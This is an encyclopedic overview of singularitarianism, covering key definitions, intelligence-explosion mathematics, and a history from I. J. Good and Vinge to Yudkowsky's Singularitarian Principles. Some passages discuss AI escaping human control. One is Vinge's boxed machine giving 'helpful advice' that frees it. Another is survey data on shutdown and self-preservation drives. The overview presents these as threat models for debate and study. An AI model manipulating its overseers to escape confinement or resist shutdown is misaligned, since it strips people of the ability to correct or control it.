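# Singularitarianism: what the movement believes about superintelligence, and where sceptics and alignment researchers disagree

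## What the singularity is and what the three camps disagree about

Singularitarianism is a movement of people who expect technology to produce minds far more intelligent than today's humans, and who think people should deliberately shape how those minds come about. Most expect the minds to be machines, though some have put their hopes in brain–computer interfaces or biological enhancement. They call the change these minds would bring "the Singularity". The movement came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.

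Two other groups appear in nearly every argument about singularitarianism. Sceptics deny one or more of the movement's claims. Alignment researchers study how to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend, and many of them share the movement's expectations without calling themselves singularitarians. Much of the disagreement among the three groups arises because they use a few key words differently.

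### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. A program that can only plan routes or play chess is not an AGI. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the futurist David Wood, who calls himself a singularitarian, explains the difference through common sense, which would let an AGI handle an unexpected situation at least as well as a person.

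Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on which people a system must match and at which tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at roughly the median human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several rival definitions. One, from OpenAI's founding charter, is based on economic tasks but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many count as "most". Another, common in surveys of experts, requires a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical worker. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) set a much higher bar, asking respondents about AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore only be using different definitions.

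Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A chess engine that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it is superior only at chess. *From AGI to ASI* treats AGI and superintelligence as regions on one continuous scale, with no sharp line between them.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend, and alignment is also the name of the research that tries to achieve this. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Gordon Worley's early introduction to the movement, gives a comic example of misalignment. Someone tells an AI to love its creator, and the AI follows the words but misses the point, turning the universe into copies of its creator. Alignment differs from goodness, since a system perfectly aligned with a tyrant would do what the tyrant wanted. It also differs from control, which is people's ability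 to correct a system or shut it down whatever its goals. A superintelligence could in principle treat everyone kindly even if nobody could stop it.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to organise the movement, complained that people mixed several ideas together under the word "singularity". His 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, distinguishes three ideas and gives each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

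The *accelerating change* camp's core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty did. People tend to miss this because they expect change to continue at the pace they remember. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the camp's best-known advocate.

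The *horizon* sense concerns prediction. Every forecast rests on the unstated assumption that humans are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, as they have been for all of their history. The core claim is that the future becomes different in kind once something more intelligent exists. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee that future at all, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing as well as it does. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the change as "a throwing away of all the previous rules".

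Wood argues in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* that it makes sense to warn about an event even if it is unforeseeable. The example is a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger, which everybody knows will do terrible damage even though nobody can tell when it will go off. The argument works, but only by weakening the claim that the singularity is unforeseeable, because anyone who can say that the outcome will be momentous has foreseen something about it.

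An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next easier or faster. In Worley's simple version, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs another that doubles the speed again in half the time. The core claim is only that such a loop exists once technology can improve on human intelligence. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

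A little mathematics shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, starts with an equation that economists use for feedback of this kind:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the capability of the AI system, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into growth. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. When r is 2, each takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit inside two years, at the end of which A is infinite in the equation. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Few people in the field, if any, expect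 a real system to reach it, because some physical limit would constrain growth first and the equation would no longer apply.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, as with the equation dA/dt = A log A. If each AI system needs some fixed minimum time to produce its successor, no mathematical singularity can occur, however large the gain in each round. So a person can expect an intelligence explosion, even a very fast one, without expecting a singularity in the mathematical sense.

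The three core claims support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. She accepts the strong form of accelerating change. But she rejects the strong horizon claim, because she thinks she can predict what happens after smarter minds arrive, and the strong explosion claim, under which progress would stop following Moore's law once those minds took over chip design.

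The same distinction helps with an objection from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Nils Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kelly told him the singularity will always seem to be about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before liftoff. Kelly is right that exponential curves have no special point. The objection is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because if r were greater than 1, the doubling times would get measurably shorter.

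*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one years or more. The word "slow" misleads many newcomers. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to beginners, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but also considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". He expects progress to become extremely fast, but without a sudden jump.

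### The questions that divide people

In an essay on the Singularitarian stance, Wood asks whether AGI can exist, when it might arrive, how large its impact would be, how far people could control it, and whether the results would be good or devastating. The same questions apply equally well to superintelligence, with the added question of whether anyone should build it.

Whether superintelligence is possible depends on whether human thought includes something that no artefact could have. People who think it is possible disagree about when it might arrive, usually because they disagree about how many discoveries are still missing. If present machine learning methods are enough, the wait could be short. If the field needs a dozen new ideas, nobody can predict when they will come, although one idea might take the place of several.

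How large the effect would be depends partly on how quickly the change comes. A society with thirty years to adjust to a new kind of mind faces a different problem from one with thirty days, even if the mind is the same.

Field surveyed 111 experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. He asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 1.3, while academics gave it 2.9. The two groups were much closer on whether drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems, with safety researchers averaging 3.7 and academics about 3.4. These numbers are rough, since only about one respondent in eleven worked on safety and most of those had come through a single Cambridge fellowship.

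Whether a superintelligence would be good without human effort is a separate question from whether people could control it. Some people believe that a sufficiently intelligent system would see what is right and do it. Wood, writing for Transpolitica, calls this supposed quality "superethics" and argues against counting on it. People who do count on it can be relaxed about losing control, and may even welcome it. A different hope, called alignment by default, is that ordinary training would produce a system that does what people intend, without special alignment work. People who reject both ideas need working alignment methods or a reliable off switch, and preferably both.

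The remaining question is *should anyone build it*. Field offered four answers: never; eventually but not soon; soon but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. The question is partly about values, but *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compared opposing experts' reasoning, found that they disagree about existential risk mainly over predictions and causes, and hardly at all over which outcomes are desirable. One disputed point was whether society's habit of fixing technologies after they go wrong would help against a mistake that left no chance to correct it.

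### The three camps

"Singularitarian" has a strict use and a loose one, and in the strict use it means an activist. The word already referred to people who advocated the idea of a singularity when Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". People do not qualify if they only expect the event, or if they work towards a private version in which one person or group gains superhuman powers and leaves everybody else behind.

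The loose use covers anyone who predicts a singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. Kurzweil's use falls between the loose and strict ones, since he asks only that people understand the Singularity and reflect on what it means for their own lives. Critics tend to use the word most broadly. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied it to everyone who thinks superintelligence likely and dangerous, including people who want to prevent it from ever arriving. Under the strict use, those people are close to being opponents of the movement.

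Sceptics do not share a single view. Some hold that machines cannot think. Floridi calls these people "AItheists" and rejects their view as well. He considers true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", and thinks the serious danger is that people will misuse ordinary digital technology. Kelly expects steady, uneven improvement and doubts both the paradise and the apocalypse. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats the inevitability of superintelligence as a story that technology leaders tell, in which they are humanity's protectors.

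Most alignment researchers think that superintelligence is possible and that it would not be safe without work. They seldom talk about "the singularity" now, which AISafety.info attributes to inconsistent use of the term. They disagree about how hard the safety work is. Some expect ordinary research to be enough, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers the problem of controlling a superintelligence effectively unsolvable.

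| Question | Singularitarians | Sceptics | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible? | Yes | From "never" to "yes, but nobody knows how" to a plain yes | Yes, with few exceptions |
| When? | Within decades or much sooner; some refuse to name a date | Late this century, centuries away, or never | From a few years to several decades |
| How large an effect? | It would transform human life or end it | From slight to very large but gradual | Very large; they dispute how suddenly |
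| Could people control it? | From "yes, by careful design" to "not once it exists" | Often yes, as with other tools | From "yes, after enough research" to "never" |
| Would it be good without effort? | Divided | Many reject the question, since a tool has no aims of its own | No; they dispute how much effort it needs |
| Should anyone build it? | Yes in the strict use; in the loose use, anything from "at once" to "never" | Divided; many find the question idle | From "yes, with care" to "not soon" to "never" |

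The three camps overlap. Yudkowsky wrote the strict definition of a Singularitarian, and the institute he co-founded became known for alignment research. A large share of the field's early members also came to it through Singularitarianism. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff inside a single project, but he too expects change to become very fast eventually. A strict Singularitarian who decides that nobody should build a superintelligence no longer meets the definition, even if their beliefs about what such a machine could do stay the same.

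## From Good and Vinge to the first Singularitarians, 1965 to 1998

The idea of an intelligence explosion came from Irving John Good, a British statistician, about thirty years before a movement formed around it. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, and the two talked about intelligent machines during that work.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that a capable enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

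Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build the first such machine. He reasoned that the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but our ancestors had human form for only the last million or so. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. His guess for the date was 1978.

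The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
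5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the third follows from the definition. A critic can still deny that anyone will ever build such a machine, though Good thought it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. A critic can also deny that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine might manage only a slightly better one, take a long time to do it, or leave its successor with a harder problem than the one it solved. Good himself noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He also wondered whether an artificial brain above a certain size would be impossible to organise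 and become "mentally unbalanced". He thought such a limit unlikely, but had no proof.

People who quote the passage usually leave out the condition about docility, as the documentary film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is strange because Good expected the designers to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would need its honest cooperation before they had any control over it, and advice from a machine that wasn't docile would be worthless.

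Yet Good opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat thinks Good believed people faced problems, such as the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in the opening sentence should be "extinction".

### Vinge's essay

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point beyond which accelerating technology would end human affairs as people knew them. Good did not use the word. Vernor Vinge began speaking about a singularity in the 1980s and tied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He set out his case at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

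Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a friend had pointed out that, for three decades, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years.

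The dates rested mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which was a weak basis for them. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Nobody knew when that would happen. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people assumed, which could put the gap at a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design work, and there might never be a singularity.

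But he was sure it would happen if it could. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a government banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules and using their results safely. Vinge argued against barriers by comparing the machine's position to being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One minute for them is almost two years for you, and sooner or later you would think of "helpful advice" that also happened to set you free. The argument depends on the masters acting on the advice, but a machine whose advice nobody ever uses is hardly worth building. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the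 machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous kind. This second argument would fail if safe machines turned out to be just as useful.

Vinge called the prisoner in this example "weakly superhuman" because it only thinks faster than people do. He expected "strong" superhumanity to be a much larger change. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight, and he thought the gap between people and their successors could be similar.

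Vinge thought human extinction was possible but not the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals, and suggested that a superhuman civilisation might find uses for minds of roughly human ability, for instance as components inside other devices. He had hoped that improving human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but ended up unsure, because it could create "a rather sinister elite" and because humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

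One passage in the essay gave later activists a reason to try to influence the singularity. Vinge thought nobody could prevent it, but he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off. He argued that people could still choose the starting conditions, and that some conditions would be less hostile to humans than others. He admitted that it might not be clear which way to push.

### The mathematics of self-improvement

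Vinge wrote of a runaway but gave no equations. Yudkowsky offered some arithmetic in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as intelligent as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

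2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series is a special case of the economists' feedback equation, here with I for intelligence in place of A, and p in place of r:

dI/dt = kIᵖ

As before, intelligence grows exponentially when p equals 1 and reaches infinity at a definite date when p is above 1. When p is below 1, it still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Take a system that starts at I = 1, with k = 0.1 per year and p = 2. The solution is

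I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

where t is the time in years. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero after 10 years, and there the value of I has no limit. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25. Raising k to 0.25 gives exactly Yudkowsky's series, with a first doubling of two years and an end after four.

The table shows the same starting point and the same k with three values of p.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
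|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

After five years the three systems are still fairly close together, so an observer could not easily tell from early measurements which curve a system was on. Once p is above 1, its size also greatly affects how long the system takes to reach infinity. For a system that starts at I = 1, that time is 1/((p − 1)k). With k still at 0.1, it is 100 years if p is 1.1 and 1,000 years if p is 1.01.

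None of this shows that real minds follow the equation. Applying it requires assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, that k and p stay constant as the system improves, and that nothing outside the system, such as a chip factory or a slow experiment, delays its progress. Nobody in the 1990s had measured p for a self-improving AI system.

In 1998 Hanson compared Yudkowsky's arithmetic with history. If more thinking shortened the doubling time in proportion, doubling the number of people working on computer hardware should halve it, and he doubted that anyone expected that. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching speed-up. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series only to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He also called the scenario pessimistic, because its computers became faster without becoming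 better at thinking.

### The Extropians and the word "Singularitarian"

Hanson and Yudkowsky had this exchange on the email list of the Extropians, a circle of libertarian transhumanists that formed around the philosopher Max More at the end of the 1980s. They took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. They hoped to live much longer, enhance their minds and copy human minds into computers, and they expected free markets and technology to make this possible. Their politics affected what kind of singularity they wanted. Good had proposed that there should eventually be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian who wrote about Vinge's ideas, instead wanted a "free-market Society of Mind" in which many agents pursued different goals without coercion.

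Mark Plus, another Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. The term did not yet imply a commitment to act on that belief. Many Extropians did not share it, including Max More, who wrote in 1998 that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson felt that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's version. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September 1998. Good was invited but did not contribute.

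Most of the commenters accepted that machines could match people, which Vinge remarked on because audiences elsewhere usually doubted it. Their objections were mostly about what would happen afterwards.

Hanson and More thought Vinge expected change to come too fast. Hanson's main point was that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Better software had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. Hanson returned to this argument at much greater length in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. More asked why a machine of human intelligence should quickly produce a superhuman one when human scientists had not managed it. He added that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work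 with slower people and companies.

Vinge replied that machines would outpace humans much as humans outpace natural selection. Natural selection tests changes through the survival and death of animals. Humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would run such trials faster still. He thought the change would probably be very quick, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer". Hanson objected that most people would accept a transformation of this size over a billion years, but Vinge was predicting one within a few years without an analysis to support the difference. Hanson had the stronger argument, because Vinge's analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress but no way to tell whether the transition would take weeks or decades.

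The claim that nobody could understand what came after the singularity drew the most criticism. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and could probably grasp the general nature of a greater mind if someone explained it. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that even a superintelligence would have to obey known limits, such as the speed of light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they couldn't tell which actions would help.

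Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view and had come to find it more plausible over the previous five or ten years, although his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He was content to defend a weaker one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He also agreed that the word "singularity" misled people by suggesting that something would become infinite, which he had never meant.

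Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would take over. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very intelligent machines might not want to rule either, or might want resources that people don't use. Vinge thought this possible, but warned that even if the greatest minds went elsewhere, lesser superhuman ones might stay behind. He was more worried about two countries racing to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. He thought both would take very big risks in the final hours, and that this "might be a real extinction event".

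Vinge also raised an objection, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He suggested that the most software can do might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same fixed amount of capability, so a machine a thousand times more powerful would gain only about ten times that amount. He did not say this was true, but he ranked a failure to manage complex software as the second most likely future, after a very fast takeoff. He thought a singularity was probably on its way if programmers of the largest systems gave up exact, predictable methods for ones that resembled biology.

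Yudkowsky disagreed with almost everyone, writing that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and that he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose. He reasoned that people don't know what is ultimately good, and that superintelligent minds would be better at finding out and more likely to act on it. He concluded that programmers should not give an AI fixed goals, such as serving humans, because it might come to interpret the words in unexpected ways.

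Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this and distrusted the feeling. He noted that many successful ideologies had included the claim that something was both good and inevitable, but added that such a claim is sometimes true.

In a comment in the same collection, Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky on the main point. He saw no reason why a mind would adopt worthier goals merely because it had become intelligent enough. A superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, if someone built it to do so. It would keep whatever basic values its makers gave it, so the outcome depended on those values. Yudkowsky thought that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years.

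## The Singularitarian Principles and the Singularity Institute, 1999 to 2001

In March 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, set about assembling the team he had said he needed. In *NOW: What needs doing* (Yudkowsky 1999), he asked the other Extropians for a foundation with a few million dollars to turn his AI design into working code. He also wanted a private mailing list where supporters could discuss money and immediate decisions rather than ideology.

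He set up the list himself, and it opened on 11 April. Its charter gives the date as Sunday 11 March, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats that date. But 11 March was a Thursday that year, and on 23 March he was still looking for someone to host the list.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, said he would vet every member for time, brains, influence or money. Because the movement had plenty of brains and little money, he expected to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but they could not debate whether a future was desirable in principle. He sent those debates, including whether to build the superintelligence that members were planning, back to the Extropians' list.

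### From belief to activism

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published the Singularitarian Principles, which changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from a believer to an activist. "Singularity" now referred to the event rather than the idea, and "-arian" meant a partisan.

In an early draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle a strict test that even an AI could pass or fail, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. So he kept four as a definition and offered the other five as a description of what most members thought.

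The text in circulation today is a revision from 19 April 2001 and contains material of different ages. One passage refers to the creation of the Singularity Institute as a future event, so it must have been written before July 2000. The passages on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence built to benefit humanity, are almost certainly later. He noted in October 2000 that the Principles needed revision, and he released the first version of his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* the day before he revised them. He later disowned nearly everything he had written up to 2001.

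### The four defining principles

The principle called **Singularity** concerns what members believe about the event. Yudkowsky thought that imagining a far greater mind changes people by giving them something more rational to imitate. He also thought the details of the belief should make little difference to what people did. Someone who expected only very fast economic growth should work on roughly the same things as someone who expected the planet to become a computer. This is doubtful, because studying the motives of a superintelligence would be one of the most important tasks for the second person, while the first would have little reason to do it.

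**Activism** requires members to act. He gave rough marks of 25% for helping when an opportunity comes up, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning on a large scale and creating them. He admitted that for many members activism might, for the time being, mean waiting for something to do.

Under the principle of **Ultratechnology**, the Singularity had to be a natural event that people brought about with technology. Yudkowsky's test was whether the method involved pressing a button or chanting a spell. A new philosophy of life did not count as greater intelligence, because it changed no hardware. Members could have religious motives, and could even believe the event would trigger Armageddon, if they kept the belief out of the engineering and mostly kept quiet about it. He expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" and wanted grounds for disowning them. Later writers still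 compared the movement with a religion.

**Globalism** requires members to share whatever fate they expect for everyone else. *The Singularitarian Principles* compares the word "Singularitarian" with "libertarian", since a person who wants liberty only for themselves is not a libertarian, whatever their reasons. A member can be in it "for the godhood", but must think godhood is open to all. A member who thinks the first group to build an AI will control the universe must be willing to let another Singularitarian build it.

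Yudkowsky himself doubted that one group could win in this way. He thought the forces involved would be so large that differences between people would not matter. But a very powerful machine could still treat some people differently from others if its goals required it. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that the outcome would depend on the values its makers gave it.

### The five descriptive principles

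**Apotheosis** is the hope that every human being could go on growing in mind and character forever. Members did not have to make it their first priority, but Yudkowsky hoped they would be open to it. His reasons were largely altruistic. He wrote that he could face the existence of child abuse, poverty and death because he was working to end them permanently.

He accepted that this future might be impossible, for instance if superintelligences had no reason to care about people and used them for "spare atoms". In the 2001 text he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still called this "probably true", but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. He gave up the rest of the belief over the next few years.

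Yudkowsky based the principle of **Intelligence** on an argument from past error. A Neanderthal or an ancient Greek would have got the deepest questions wrong because the necessary arguments did not exist yet. People today are probably in the same position, so they should want a mind that can find the arguments they have missed. He called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. In practice, the principle meant being willing to call an idea stupid even when it served the cause.

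It is a good argument for humility and for wanting better thinkers, but it is hard to reconcile with haste. Someone who expects to be wrong about the most important questions has a reason to avoid irreversible steps.

**Independence** means that each member pursues the Singularity as a personal goal and would carry on if every other member died. He gave an example in which Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a project and Bob hires Carol to work on it. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. He conceded that this principle reflected his own philosophy more than the other principles did, and that nobody knew how well it would work.

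**Nonsuppression** forbids members to hold back other people's technologies by law or sabotage. The principle came from the movement's Extropian background. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of the Extropians, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that they wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky applied the rule even to nanotechnology, building things molecule by molecule, although he thought it would lead to a short global war. He reasoned that for everyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, somebody else felt the opposite, and both would lose if they fought. A law against nanotechnology would also make it easier to pass one against AI. And no human could be sure which technologies were safe to suppress, since an AI's hardware might require nanotechnology. Members could still oppose a project that deliberately attacked theirs.

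### The case for haste

The remaining principle, **Solidarity**, is that members should see the Singularity as something they do on humanity's side. It includes his main argument for speed, that humanity's best chance of survival was to create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky began from the claim that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards exist. He argued that if people survive another thousand years, someone will experiment with brains or write an AI, and that over a million years evolution would produce a superintelligence anyway. He added that if a species could stay at the human level forever, an older one would have filled the universe by now. But he also admitted that no outcome he could think of, including a successful Singularity, explained why the sky looks empty, so the empty sky does not favour his view. The rest of his claim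 may well be right, but expecting a superintelligence within a thousand years is not a reason to hurry in the next ten.

Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence quickly because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could kill everyone. He wrote that "sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence", and thought people could only choose which came first. Nobody had built such weapons by 2026, but he could not have known that. The deeper problem with his argument is that a superintelligence could make the weapons itself, and in his own plan the AI would develop nanotechnology within days. Building the AI first helps only if it would handle that technology better than governments would.

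He thought it would, because an intelligence "can have conscience" and would not destroy blindly. This argument shows only that a good outcome is possible. A mind that wanted to fill the universe with park benches, to use Bostrom's example, could destroy deliberately to achieve that goal.

He next argued that delay means more deaths. About 150,000 people die every day, or roughly 55 million a year. If a superintelligence would end all those deaths, as he hoped, a year's delay would lead to 55 million more of them. But about six billion people were alive at the time, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of a superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.9 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

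Yudkowsky answered that waiting "would not alter the fundamental options". Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, gave a reason to think it might. Worley thought the risk of disaster was high if somebody built the AI at once, but expected it to fall within a few years as people learned to make AI Friendly. Worley still opposed delay, because the same research brought the Singularity closer and made it safer. This argument depends on safety research keeping pace with everything else, which Worley assumed.

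Finally, Yudkowsky argued that bans would leave dangerous work to worse actors. If Western democracies slowed nanotechnology, he thought, rogue states or terrorists would develop it in secret. He compared this with nuclear weapons, arguing that a refusal to develop them could have given victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. He did support efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed.

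This objection is reasonable against a ban in only some of the countries that could do the work, but much weaker against a ban that all of them enforced. It also leaves out the possibility that a secret project would be slower, with fewer people and less equipment. More than twenty years later, the institute he co-founded called for a ban.

Yudkowsky wrote that creating a superintelligence "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share" even if people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", and thought that dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He ranked it far below Apotheosis, and raised it partly because he thought a frightening idea loses some of its power once people discuss it openly.

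The passage weakens his case about survival, because a machine that is certain to kill everyone cannot protect people from a weapon that might. He also assumes that whatever replaced humanity would be better.

### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which appeared on the same day as the Principles, set a target date of 2010 for a superintelligence and said 2005 would be preferable. Yudkowsky treated these as deadlines rather than the most likely dates, and worked them out by guessing when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate.

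| Technology | His estimate at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking brains with computers | 2020 |
| Working adults whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Copying human minds into computers | 2040 |

On these numbers, AI had to arrive at least ten years early to come before nanotechnology, and copying minds into computers had to arrive thirty years early. He thought AI could arrive that early because money and programmers could speed it up more easily than the alternatives.

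His first planned steps were commercial. He wanted volunteers to write Flare, a programming language that would make it easy to attach notes to any part of a program, and Aicore, a free framework for adding some reasoning ability to ordinary software. The first product would help programmers find bugs and write code. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have a part of the brain for vision but none for code. He thought an AI with a built-in sense for code could save companies so much money that an industry would grow up around it, and the project would benefit from that industry's improvements.

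Later versions would learn to rewrite their own code. The last stage was Elisson, a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. His model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in fields from games to chip design.

He expected Elisson to pass quickly through the human level. He argued that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so a small gain in intelligence near the human level should bring a large gain in programming skill. Neanderthals never had computers, so the comparison cannot show how large the gain would be.

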